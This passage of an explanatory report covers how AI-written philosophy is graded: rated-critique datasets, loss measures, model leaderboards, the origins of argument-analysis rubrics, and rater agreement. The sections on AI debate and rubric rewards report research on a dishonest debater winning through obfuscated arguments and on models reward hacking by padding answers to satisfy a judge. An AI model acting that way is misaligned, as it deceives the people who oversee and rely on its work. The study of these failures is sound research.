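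The critique's only point is mistaken, and Cooper gave it 0 overall, 0 for correctness, and 0 for the product of strength and centrality. One might quibble that it deserves slightly more for correctness, since the critic is right that the argument is valid. Cooper gave it full marks for clarity and for sticking to a single issue, and found no dead weight in it.

A successful critique attacks line 2, "All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true." This premise has no moral vocabulary, but it covers her moral beliefs too, so anyone who accepts it is committed to whatever she thinks people ought to do. The premise therefore isn't purely factual, and it is the source of the "ought" in the conclusion, which the failed critique located in line 1. This objection has a centrality of 1, because the conclusion doesn't follow without line 2.

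Its strength is also high, though perhaps not quite 1. A defender could say that we might learn how reliable Aunt Dahlia is from her track record, as we do with a doctor. But to assess her track record on moral questions, we would already need to know some moral truths.

### A model gets it wrong

Claude Opus 4 gave the failed critique 0.9 overall. It made the same mistake as the critic by praising the critic for noticing the hidden "ought" in line 1 and calling the result "devastating". Its written justification is fluent and goes through the rubric item by item.

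To put a number on such errors, Cooper and colleagues take the difference between the model's score and the human's on each item and add these differences up with weights:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each name stands for the size of the difference on that item, so a model that matched the human exactly would have a loss of 0. The table shows this calculation for Claude Opus 4 and the failed critique.

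| Item | Cooper | Claude Opus 4 | Difference | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Strength × centrality | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 0.73 |

The loss of 0.73, out of a maximum of 1, was about three times Claude Opus 4's average of 0.242 over the dataset. Almost all of it comes from a single misjudgment. Because the overall score starts from the product of strength and centrality, a model that wrongly rates a critique as successful is penalized on both strength and the overall score, which together carry 70% of the weight.

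If the human gives the critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the loss is instead half the difference in overall scores plus half the difference in clarity. This is because a rater who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably say whether it is correct or what it refutes.

### Comparing critiques in pairs

One weakness of this kind of loss is that it depends on how high a model's scores tend to be. Because the experts' overall scores average a little over 0.3, a model that gave every critique about 0.3 would look respectable even if it had no understanding of them. A model with a good understanding of the critiques would look bad if its scores were too high across the board.

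Cooper and colleagues checked this with mean squared error, which averages the squares of the differences. Only a few of the best models did better than giving every critique the average score. Mean squared error also favors hedged scores. Suppose every human rating is 0 or 1 and a model picks the right one 80% of the time. Its error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1, but only 0.16 if it answers 0.2 or 0.8, even though it is no better at telling good critiques from bad.

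Their other measure avoids this because it uses only which of two critiques of the same position a model prefers. The loss is zero if the model prefers the same critique as the expert, the gap between the expert's two scores if it prefers the other, and half that gap if it rates them equally. For example, if an expert gives two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a model that reverses them loses only 0.02, which seems sensible because a gap that small may be noise. Cooper and colleagues average these losses over the pairs for each position and then over positions, and call the result the weighted pairwise ranking error rate.

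The two measures can treat the same mistake very differently. Suppose an expert gave the successful critique of Aunt Dahlia 0.9 and the failed one 0. A model that gave them 0.95 and 0.9 would have a ranking loss of zero, despite badly overrating the failed critique. A model that gave them 0.85 and 0.9 would have a ranking loss of 0.9. A ranking also can't use positions with only one critique, and it doesn't show whether a critique that a model scores 0.9 is any good. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model has written a strong objection or only a better one than its last attempt.

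### How the models of 2025 did

The ranking measure covered 856 pairs of critiques from 255 positions. The table gives selected results on both measures, where lower values are better.

| Judge | Ranking error | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
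| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 0.358 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | – |

A ranking error of 0.080 is easier to interpret when compared with random guessing. Guessing gets half of the comparisons wrong, which produces an error of half the average gap. The average gap is therefore twice the error from guessing, or roughly 0.35. GPT-5's error of 0.080 is about 23% of that, so it got a bit under a quarter of the comparisons wrong, weighting each one by how strongly the experts felt about it. The confidence intervals are around 0.02 either way, so the order of the top few models could easily be due to chance.

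At the other end, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did no better than chance. Flash-Lite still beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on the weighted loss, even though 2.5 Flash was far better at telling which critique was stronger. Presumably Flash-Lite's scores happened to lie closer to the experts' usual range. If so, this is the kind of accident the ranking measure was designed to exclude, and I would put more trust in the left-hand column.

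The earlier finding that reasoning at length ("thinking") makes little difference to judging comes from Cooper and colleagues' comparison of ten pairs of models with and without it. Thinking lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. The largest reduction was 0.015 and the largest increase, for Claude Sonnet 4, was 0.014, both within the margin of error.

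### Results since then

All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. By August 2026 the group had enlarged the dataset and named it LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. It contains 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques.

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. As with the ranking error, a model loses no points for rating every critique too high by the same amount, but critiques of different positions are now compared with each other too. The other six scores in the rubric don't affect the result, but they still help the human raters reach an overall score that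 they can explain.

Cooper and colleagues estimate that even the best possible judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings are noisy. They combine LMCA with two smaller tests, one of logical consistency and one of decision theory, into an index in which LMCA counts for 60%. As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 out of a realistic maximum of about 91. To reach that score, it needed at least about 56 on LMCA, even with full marks on both smaller tests. The best LMCA scores were well below 85, but Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start approaching that ceiling within about a year. They ran every model at its maximum effort setting, so these results don't show whether thinking has begun to help.

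Training on the ratings does help. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model trained on the dataset to rate critiques without writing out any reasoning first. After training, it agreed with the experts considerably better on critiques it hadn't seen. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques, many of them written by language models. Much of the improvement remained when the researchers had the critiques rewritten, so style alone doesn't explain it.

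Other researchers have started to use the dataset to check whether unrelated training has damaged a model's conceptual reasoning. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four smaller models to avoid large gambles and found that their conceptual reasoning, as measured by LMCA, stayed largely the same.

The dataset can also help to grade what models write. Cooper and colleagues take a position with, for example, three rated critiques and ask one model to write a fourth. Another model then rates the new critique using the rubric and the three rated critiques. Cooper and colleagues describe these ratings as fairly accurate and hope to add the test to the index. This is the closest the project comes to grading AI-written philosophy, although the model only has to object to someone else's position, not develop its own.

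## Where did these standards come from?

The argument-analysis standard in AI grading has at least three sources: the marking of student essays, the academic study of argument, and AI safety research. Some of the people who built today's graders say where they got their criteria. In other cases, the only evidence of a link is that two sets of criteria are similar.

### The philosophy classroom

Philosophy students encounter the standard in the instructions for their first essay. In *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper*, the philosopher Jim Pryor warns them that good philosophical prose routinely breaks some of the rules they learned from other teachers. His first guideline, which also opens Achieving the Dream's *64 Guidelines for Philosophy Papers*, is that a paper must give a reasoned defence of a claim, not just report the student's opinions or those of the philosophers she has read.

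Other teachers agree. Pomona College's *Advice for philosophy papers* tells students to treat a paper "primarily as an exercise in evaluating arguments", though it adds that a valid argument from wildly false premises isn't very interesting. *How to Write Philosophy* states that the aim is to give reasons for an answer, not to write beautiful prose.

These guides are alike partly because their writers borrowed from one another. Portmore (2001), in *Tips for Writing about Philosophy*, acknowledges that many of his ideas come from other guides and from colleagues' handouts, and he points readers to Pryor. George Washington University's *A Guide to Writing Philosophy Papers* says that its guidelines reflect training in the analytic tradition, and it tells students to check that their class and instructor belong to that tradition before following the guidelines.

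Marking schemes reward students for following this advice, but they reward other things too. Of the seventeen criteria in Harrell's rubric, four concern the student's own argument and two concern the student's evaluation of other people's arguments. A student who judges an argument by whether she agrees with its conclusion gets the lowest mark for evaluation. She does a little better if she checks only whether the premises and conclusion are true. To reach the top two levels, she has to check for validity, soundness and informal fallacies. The remaining criteria cover reading, analysis, synthesis, originality and style. Several of these headings match levels in Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals used by teachers of every subject, so part of the rubric probably comes from general educational theory.

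The University at Buffalo's *Undergraduate Grading Rubrics* grade essays on thesis, organisation, use of sources, argument and mechanics. An exemplary thesis is clear, novel and interesting. An exemplary argument offers strong reasons and deals with counterarguments, but the essay criteria do not mention validity. Students show that they understand validity in separate logic courses, where they translate statements into symbols and complete formal proofs.

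The *Rubric for philosophy courses at APU-SAS* states most clearly what an essay can achieve beyond competent argument. An A essay needs a clear and precise thesis, a well-supported argument, and objections with replies. An outstanding essay also needs an original thesis and some originality in the argument, such as applying a familiar argument in a new domain. An essay that reads like a list of points gets a C. Kim and Khashabi's prompt for an LLM judge includes roughly the criteria for an A but omits the originality required for an outstanding essay.

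Cooper and colleagues adapted 41 of their 442 positions from volunteers' philosophy coursework, compared with 168 from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. They cite no classroom rubric or writing guide, but their grading criteria resemble those of some instructors, who mark an objection as a separate part of an essay and expect the student to say whether it questions a premise or an inference. The criteria may reflect how the people who wrote them learned to write philosophy, but this is an inference from the resemblance.

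### Argumentation theory

The second line begins with the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, a critic of formal logic. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he argued that premises and a conclusion are too simple a model of how people argue, for example in court. His scheme has six parts. Suppose someone makes the claim that Harry is a British subject. Her data are that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant, that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, connects the data to the claim. The backing for this warrant is the law. A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strongly she means the claim, and a rebuttal states the exceptions, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners.

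In the 1970s, philosophers in North America began to study everyday arguments without formal symbols, an approach called informal logic. Two Canadians, Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, replaced the test of soundness with tests of acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. Henselmans and colleagues took the same three criteria from Trudy Govier for their LLM judges.

Computer scientists who wanted to grade arguments automatically needed a longer list. The one that many of them adopted comes from Henning Wachsmuth and others, who published it in 2017. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, set out its three dimensions:

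- cogency, or logical quality: acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it
- effectiveness, or rhetorical quality: credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate tone and good arrangement
- reasonableness, or dialectical quality: whether the argument helps to resolve a disagreement, by being acceptable to the audience, advancing the discussion and rebutting counterarguments

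A photograph of a hungry child may make a charity's appeal more effective without making it more cogent. The argument-analysis standard keeps most of the first dimension and the rebuttals from the third, but little from the second except clarity. Under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, even a critic's complaint that a position uses emotional language is usually dead weight unless it supports a substantive point.

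Ocampo and colleagues used the taxonomy to question language models. They took an existing collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, in which crowdworkers had made 13,952 comparisons between pairs of arguments, and asked twelve models which argument in each pair was better on a given dimension. In one version of the prompt, each part of the dimension became a question, such as which argument has the more relevant premises. To turn comparisons into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument *i* a strength γ*ᵢ* and estimates the probability that it beats argument *j*:

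P(*i* beats *j*) = γ*ᵢ* / (γ*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ*)

An argument with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. The best model, Llama-70B, agreed with the crowdworkers at a kappa of 0.49. That score is hard to judge because only one worker rated each pair, so nobody knows how often two workers would have agreed.

This line is the best-documented source of criteria for LLM judges. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite Toulmin, Henselmans and colleagues cite Govier, and Ocampo and colleagues cite Wachsmuth. The link to the most detailed rubric, by Cooper and colleagues, is much weaker. They cite neither Toulmin nor Wachsmuth, and they discuss datasets from computational work on argument, including those of IBM's Project Debater, mainly to explain how their own differs. The arguments in the IBM datasets are one or two sentences long, which Cooper and colleagues consider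 shallow, and crowdworkers gave each argument a single score.

Some philosophers have applied argument analysis to AI more directly. DebateLab@KIT, a computational philosophy group, works with argument maps, which are diagrams showing how claims support or attack each other. The group takes part of a map, distorts it, and asks a model to repair it. It can also train a model to prefer the correct map to a shuffled one. A shuffled map presumably contains the same claims in the wrong places, so the model has to learn how the claims are connected, whether or not they are true.

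### Debates between AI systems

The third line started outside philosophy, with the problem of how people can supervise an AI system whose work is too complicated for them to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed setting two systems against each other. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

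In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each gives only the best answer to the last point, rather than listing everything that matters about the two places. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was a sufficient objection to Alaska.

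The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question, but they support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Let *H* be a judge of limited ability and *q* a question. A judge who sees an answer *x* and then an objection *y* can settle questions of this form:

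∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

There is an answer that the judge still accepts after hearing any possible objection. One good objection defeats an answer. Longer debates let the same judge settle harder questions. In theory, with perfect debaters, the judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an impractical amount of time.

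For example, suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 above. Bob disputes the second number, so she splits that too. After about seven rounds, she has to defend a single false claim, such as that 91 is prime. The judge has to do some addition and notice that 91 is 7 times 13.

If a debate about Singer's argument came down to the kidney example, the judge would have to weigh his principle against the common reaction, and no calculation would settle that. Irving and colleagues' only experiment was also about a question with a known answer. Two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, and this raised its accuracy with six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%.

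Even on questions with right answers, the honest debater in the original scheme might need an exponential number of steps to make her case, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They designed protocols in which she can win with far fewer steps, even against an opponent who is not limited to so few.

Cooper and colleagues connect their work on grading philosophy to debate research, writing that their project can be viewed as "enabling AI for debate of conceptual issues". They say their rubric scores clarity partly because debate researchers had found that a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument, one so tangled that the honest debater knows it is wrong but can't locate the flaw. That may be why ease of reading counts for so little in the clarity score.

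### How the critique became the unit

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made raising objections a separate task rather than one move in a debate. They trained language models at OpenAI to summarise some aspect of a text, to find flaws in such summaries, and to judge whether a criticism was valid and helpful. In one example, a model summarises the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique says the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, Minecraft.

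People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. In summaries that humans had written to mislead, people who saw critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that models were getting better at explaining flaws as fast as at detecting them, so a model may detect a flaw that it can't explain.

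Saunders and colleagues assume that judging a critique is easier than judging the original work. Finding a bug in a program can take days, but checking one that somebody has pointed out may take a minute. Cooper and colleagues cite the study as earlier work on critiques in a different kind of domain. Their dataset has almost the same structure, with a position in place of the summary and an expert's ratings in place of the verdict on whether the critique helps. Whether they took this structure from Saunders and colleagues or came up with it independently isn't documented.

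The move from summaries to philosophy did require one change in the scoring. A yes or no is often enough for a summary, because the question is factual, such as whether the story takes place in a video game. But nearly every interesting philosophical position is open to some legitimate objection, so a grader limited to yes or no would have to approve many critiques, including trivial ones. Scores for centrality and strength let the grader record how much damage an objection does. Cooper and colleagues note that some questions in the American law school admission test already measure centrality crudely, by asking which statement, if true, would refute an argument. They made a few of their data points from such questions.

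Critiques are also convenient to grade. They are short and have a definite target, and a grader can compare several critiques of the same text. Models can also write them in large numbers. Cooper and colleagues generated many critiques with language models, had their best LLM judges rate them, and picked out those on which the judges disagreed. The human raters then worked on the cases that were hard for those judges. Doing the same with whole essays would take far more work, and two essays on different questions would be hard to compare.

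The group's last reason for building the dataset, given in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, is that it wants AI assistants to become useful for conceptual research on AI safety earlier, relative to their general capabilities. Cooper adds that many of the tasks involved in reducing AI risk lack practical empirical feedback, and so need the kind of argument that philosophers use. Philosophy therefore serves partly as practice for AI safety research. In 2025 only a small minority of the critiques were about AI safety, decision theory or other subjects the group especially cared about, though it planned to increase their share.

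### People and money

AI safety organisations and the companies that build the models have supported much of this work, and some names recur. The table lists the main efforts, including two prize competitions. Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* invited essays in 2024 about how AI might do philosophy. The *AI Philosophy Competition* of 2026 is for philosophical essays that are mainly AI-generated.

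| Effort | People | Institution or funder |
|---|---|---|
| Debate proposal, 2018 | Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei | OpenAI |
| Self-critiquing models, 2022 | William Saunders, Catherine Yeh, Jeff Wu, Jan Leike and others | OpenAI |
| Revised debate protocols, 2023 | Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving, Georgios Piliouras | Google DeepMind |
| Essay competition, 2024 ($25,000) | Organiser: Owen Cotton-Barratt. Judges: Andreas Stuhlmüller, Brad Saad, David Manley, Linh Chi Nguyen, Wei Dai | AI Impacts |
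| Conceptual reasoning dataset, 2025–26 | Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Linh Chi Nguyen, Alexander Kastner, Ethan Perez | Redwood Research, with Anthropic as a collaborator on the index |
| AI Philosophy Competition, 2026 ($11,000) | Organisers: Zachary Goodsell, Elliott Thornley. Judges: twelve philosophers named so far | Forethought Research |

Governments have also begun to fund debate research. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) was a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, with funding from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

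Linh Chi Nguyen, who judged the 2024 essay competition, co-wrote the dataset paper and was one of its raters. Gabriel Recchia won one of the competition's four top prizes, $3,000, for *Should we just be building more datasets?*, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Cooper and colleagues cite his later dataset of annotated errors in reasoning. Amodei, who helped write the debate proposal at OpenAI, now runs Anthropic, which collaborated on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. He, Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, who has led Redwood Research, also wrote a related proposal for supervising AI. According to Epoch AI, a team at Redwood made LMCA, the enlarged dataset.

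None of the judges named so far for the 2026 competition sat on the 2024 jury or rated critiques for the dataset. The organisers describe these judges, who include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, as philosophers. Cooper and colleagues call their six raters experts but don't describe their training.

Outsiders can't easily check the ratings. The dataset isn't public, and when the group first offered to share about half of it, in 2025, it said it would usually consider requests only from people or organisations it knew, or whose work it could evaluate very easily. Evidence of "mission alignment" or a recommendation from somebody the group trusted counted in an applicant's favour. A sceptical philosopher with no connection to AI safety would probably have had trouble getting access.

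### Which line explains most?

AI safety explains most of what is specific to grading AI-written philosophy. The dataset's builders say it is why they built the dataset, why the most detailed rubric focuses on critiques instead of essays, and where part of that rubric's clarity score comes from.

It explains much less about what makes a critique good. Saunders and colleagues counted a critique as helpful if it pointed out a legitimate shortcoming, and Irving and colleagues left the decision to a human with brief instructions. Somebody had to add the rules that a philosophical critic gets no credit for citing authorities or for refuting something the author never said. Philosophy seminars follow similar rules, so the classroom is the most likely source, even though nobody cites it. Argumentation theory better explains the standards for LLM judges that grade reasoning in general, and papers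 on those judges do cite it.

The scores might have been very different if the safety researchers had recruited literary critics as raters, even with the same positions, critiques and scale from 0 to 1.

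## Why are arguments easier to grade than conclusions?

The researchers who built the dataset of rated critiques had a practical reason for grading arguments. They thought that experts who disagree about the answers to philosophical questions can still largely agree about the arguments. This convenience case for the argument-analysis standard depends on testable claims about how consistently people grade.

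### Alice, Bob and utilitarianism

Cooper and colleagues think that on philosophical issues, evaluating arguments is less contentious and less subjective than evaluating conclusions. They think it is easier still when the grader knows which arguments and theories are already under discussion. They also think it is sometimes easier to judge one dimension of an argument at a time, such as how central it is to the issue. They assume that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions.

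In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, and Bob objects. He might say that results aren't the only thing that matters, and cite the trolley problem. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wouldn't push a man in front of it to save the same five. Or he might say that utilitarianism is hard to apply to infinite quantities. If the universe already contains infinite well-being, one more happy life doesn't increase the total.

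We can say a good deal about Bob's trolley and infinity objections to utilitarianism without knowing whether the theory is true. Both are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them. If she proposed her theory only for finite cases, the infinity objection is nearly irrelevant. If she has already discussed the theory's counterintuitive verdicts, Bob achieves little by just repeating the trolley problem. The trolley objection is more central, but it will always rely on intuition, while Bob can easily make the infinity objection very solid.

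Alice and Bob could probably both accept these assessments. But most of them concern how the objections relate to what Alice said. They don't settle how much our reluctance to push the man counts against utilitarianism, and a grader's own moral views are likely to affect the score on that question.

Cooper and colleagues admit that they can't easily justify their claims in theory, so they appeal to experience. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is decent evidence that philosophers agree about which arguments matter, but weaker evidence that they agree about which ones succeed. Hedonists, for example, also teach the experience machine, and then explain what they think is wrong with it.

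### From validity to insight

Some features of an argument are much easier to check than others. Suppose a marker is reading a first-year essay on Descartes' arguments that the mind is distinct from the body. The student reports one of them like this: Descartes can doubt that his body exists, but he can't doubt that he himself exists, so he is not his body.

Formal validity is the easiest thing to check. To show that an argument is invalid, a marker only needs another argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion. For example, Lois Lane can doubt that Clark Kent flies and can't doubt that Superman flies, but it would be false to conclude that they are different men. Once two markers agree on an argument's form, they will rarely disagree about whether it is valid. Agreeing on the form is harder, because a generous reader might add a premise that makes the argument valid.

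To check an essay's facts, a marker has to look beyond the essay. If the student says that this argument comes from the Sixth Meditation, the marker has to open the book, where she will find Descartes relying on what he can clearly and distinctly understand. Such questions have answers, but finding them takes time. Cooper and colleagues let raters guess when an empirical claim is hard to check.

**Relevance** depends on interpretation. The student objects that a blow to the head affects how people think. That is true, but Descartes accepted that mind and body affect each other. He argued that the mind could exist without the body. The marker has to decide what he was claiming before judging whether the objection counts against it, and two careful readers may decide differently.

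**Strength** is a matter of degree. Descartes' contemporary Antoine Arnauld pointed out that someone can clearly understand that a triangle is right-angled and still doubt Pythagoras' theorem, though the theorem holds for every such triangle. Perhaps, then, we can clearly understand the mind without the body even though it can't exist without one. This objection is plainly relevant, but philosophers still disagree about how much it weakens Descartes' argument. Cooper and colleagues found it especially hard to settle on strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8. When two raters differed by less than 0.3 in this range, they sometimes found no concrete reason for the difference, though they usually could when one rater gave 0.01 and the other 0.1.

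**Insight** is the hardest quality to check, because the marker has to compare the essay with everything else people have said on the subject. A first-year student who thought of Arnauld's objection herself would be impressive, but she would add nothing to the literature. Insight also has little effect on the overall score under Cooper and colleagues' rubric.

This order is only plausible, since it doesn't come from a study of philosophy essays, but research on other exams fits it. *Inter-rater Reliability* (2013), a report on data from the British exam board OCR, found that markers agreed more on items that carried fewer marks. A strength score is also nearly always partial credit, and Seuti and Ray Choudhury's review of research on automated marking in *S-GRADES* (2026) cites a study in which models were good at telling right answers from wrong ones but weak at giving partial credit.

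Evidence on how well philosophy markers agree is limited. Times Higher Education's *Judgment calls* describes an informal test in which academics marked the same first-year essay on Descartes' arguments, each using their own department's criteria. Most marks fell around the border between a lower and an upper second, the two middle classes of a British degree, according to the magazine's *Here's a shock*. One marker failed the essay for borderline plagiarism rather than for its reasoning. The magazine didn't claim the test was scientific. Most undergraduate essays get one of those two classes anyway, so the markers might have agreed almost as well if they had barely read this one.

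### When the grade becomes a reward

The features that graders can check also influence what models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind of answer that earned a high one. For mathematics, the reward can come from an answer key. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics instead, for questions in medicine and science. For each question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. An LLM judge then decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share:

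*r* = Σ *wⱼcⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*

Here *cⱼ* is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *wⱼ* is the weight of that criterion. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A response that met one essential and one optional criterion but missed an important one would get 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. An answer key is the special case where the only criterion is that the response matches the stored answer.

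In another version, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall mark out of ten. A model trained this way scored 35.9% on a set of medical conversations, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on overall marks from a judge without a rubric. When the criteria came from a model that hadn't seen a reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%.

That drop matters for philosophy, which has no reference answers in the relevant sense. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a fixed list of generic criteria, such as concision and correct information, worked less well than criteria written for each question. "State your premises and answer objections" is also a generic list. A philosopher could write specific criteria for each essay question, but she would be deciding in advance which considerations count. Still, 32.0% is well above 23.9%, so rubrics can improve training even without an answer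 key. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites work that extends the method to the humanities.

In their own experiments, they trained a small model on medical questions using rubrics and a fairly reliable judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with those it gave before training. The three models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when they weren't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

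Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that people can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria that require it to be correct or to leave something out. The evidence is correlational, and they trained only one model in each condition. But the worry also applies to philosophy, where the criterion "addresses potential counterarguments" rewards a response for containing something. A model could learn to add a paragraph of objections to everything it writes. Cooper and colleagues' rubric is less exposed to this because errors and padding lower the overall score.

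A weak judge makes the problem worse. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers, the three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end, weighted by importance. In about a sixth of all the judging errors that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the judge gave credit to a response that made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. In philosophy, a judge making this error would credit an assertion as if it were an argument.

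One way to watch for such errors, described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to grade each test response twice, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family, and track the gap between the scores. To use this method for philosophy, someone would first have to show that the stronger judge grades philosophy well.

Rubric rewards have also spread to subjects with answer keys. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes researchers who use these rewards in mathematics to penalise bad steps that checking against an answer key would miss. Grading only the answer would have been easier, so at least in mathematics people grade arguments for reasons other than convenience.

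### Fifty-two critiques

A rubric is a poor source of rewards if two careful people get very different scores from it. Cooper and colleagues tested for such disagreement on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Linh Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner scored all 52, while a fifth rater scored the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. At first, the raters couldn't see one another's scores. They then discussed their disagreements in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours, with some further discussion in writing. Their instructions were to change a score only for reasons to do with the critique or the position, and never merely because others disagreed.

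The table shows how far the ratings were from the average of the final human ratings, measured by the weighted loss described earlier, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Ratings | All 52 critiques | The critiques that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Humans before discussion | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
| Humans after discussion | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

Even before the discussion, every human's ratings were closer to the final average than GPT-5's, though on the smaller set the furthest human's were only just closer. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because their ratings counted towards the average and GPT-5's didn't. For example, if three raters give a critique 0.4 and a fourth gives it 0.8, the average is 0.5, so the fourth rater is 0.3 from the average but 0.4 from the other raters.

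The scores after discussion also took an unusual amount of effort, roughly nine minutes of meeting time per critique. The other raters' agreement with Cooper's first ratings in the main dataset is a better guide to how people grade on their own. Oesterheld's average loss against those ratings was 0.139 on 209 critiques, Nguyen's was 0.151 on 103, and Kastner's was 0.159 on 127. GPT-5's loss on the same three sets was between 0.204 and 0.211. So Cooper's colleagues matched her ratings more closely than the best model of 2025 did, but by a much smaller margin than the scores after discussion suggest.

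Some of the inconsistency had nothing to do with philosophical disagreement. Cooper's first ratings of the 52 critiques were 0.123 from the final average. After she rechecked most of them, but before she saw any other person's ratings, the distance was 0.077. She could compare her ratings with those of the best LLM judges while rechecking, but rereading seemed to help her much more than the comparison did.

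### What the raters couldn't settle

Any two raters ended up within 0.3 of each other on the vast majority of critiques they had initially disagreed on. A difference of 0.3 is still enough to separate a serious objection from a near-refutation.

Most of the large initial disagreements arose because raters had read the position or the critique differently, or had different views about how much detail a critique needs to refute something. Disagreements about correctness were usually easy to resolve, since raters had often just misjudged by eye what share of the claims was true.

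One result fits the convenience case very well. The raters closely agreed on the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. But this was a single critique, and Cooper and colleagues report no scores for the conclusions themselves, so we don't know how much more the raters would have disagreed about those. A direct test would ask the same people how likely each position is to be true and compare the spread of their answers with the spread of their ratings.

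Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters had interpreted the text differently and still found each other's interpretations implausible. Differing interpretations were perhaps the biggest source of lasting disagreement in the rest of the dataset too.

Another critique relied on an intuition. It targeted the position that lack of money doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only active interference by other people can do that. The critic imagines two people without legs, one who was born that way and one whose legs the government removed just after birth. Since both live with the same limits, the critic finds it odd to call the first free to walk around and the second unfree. Cooper rated the critique's strength at 0.3, and the other three raters gave it between 0.7 and 0.83.

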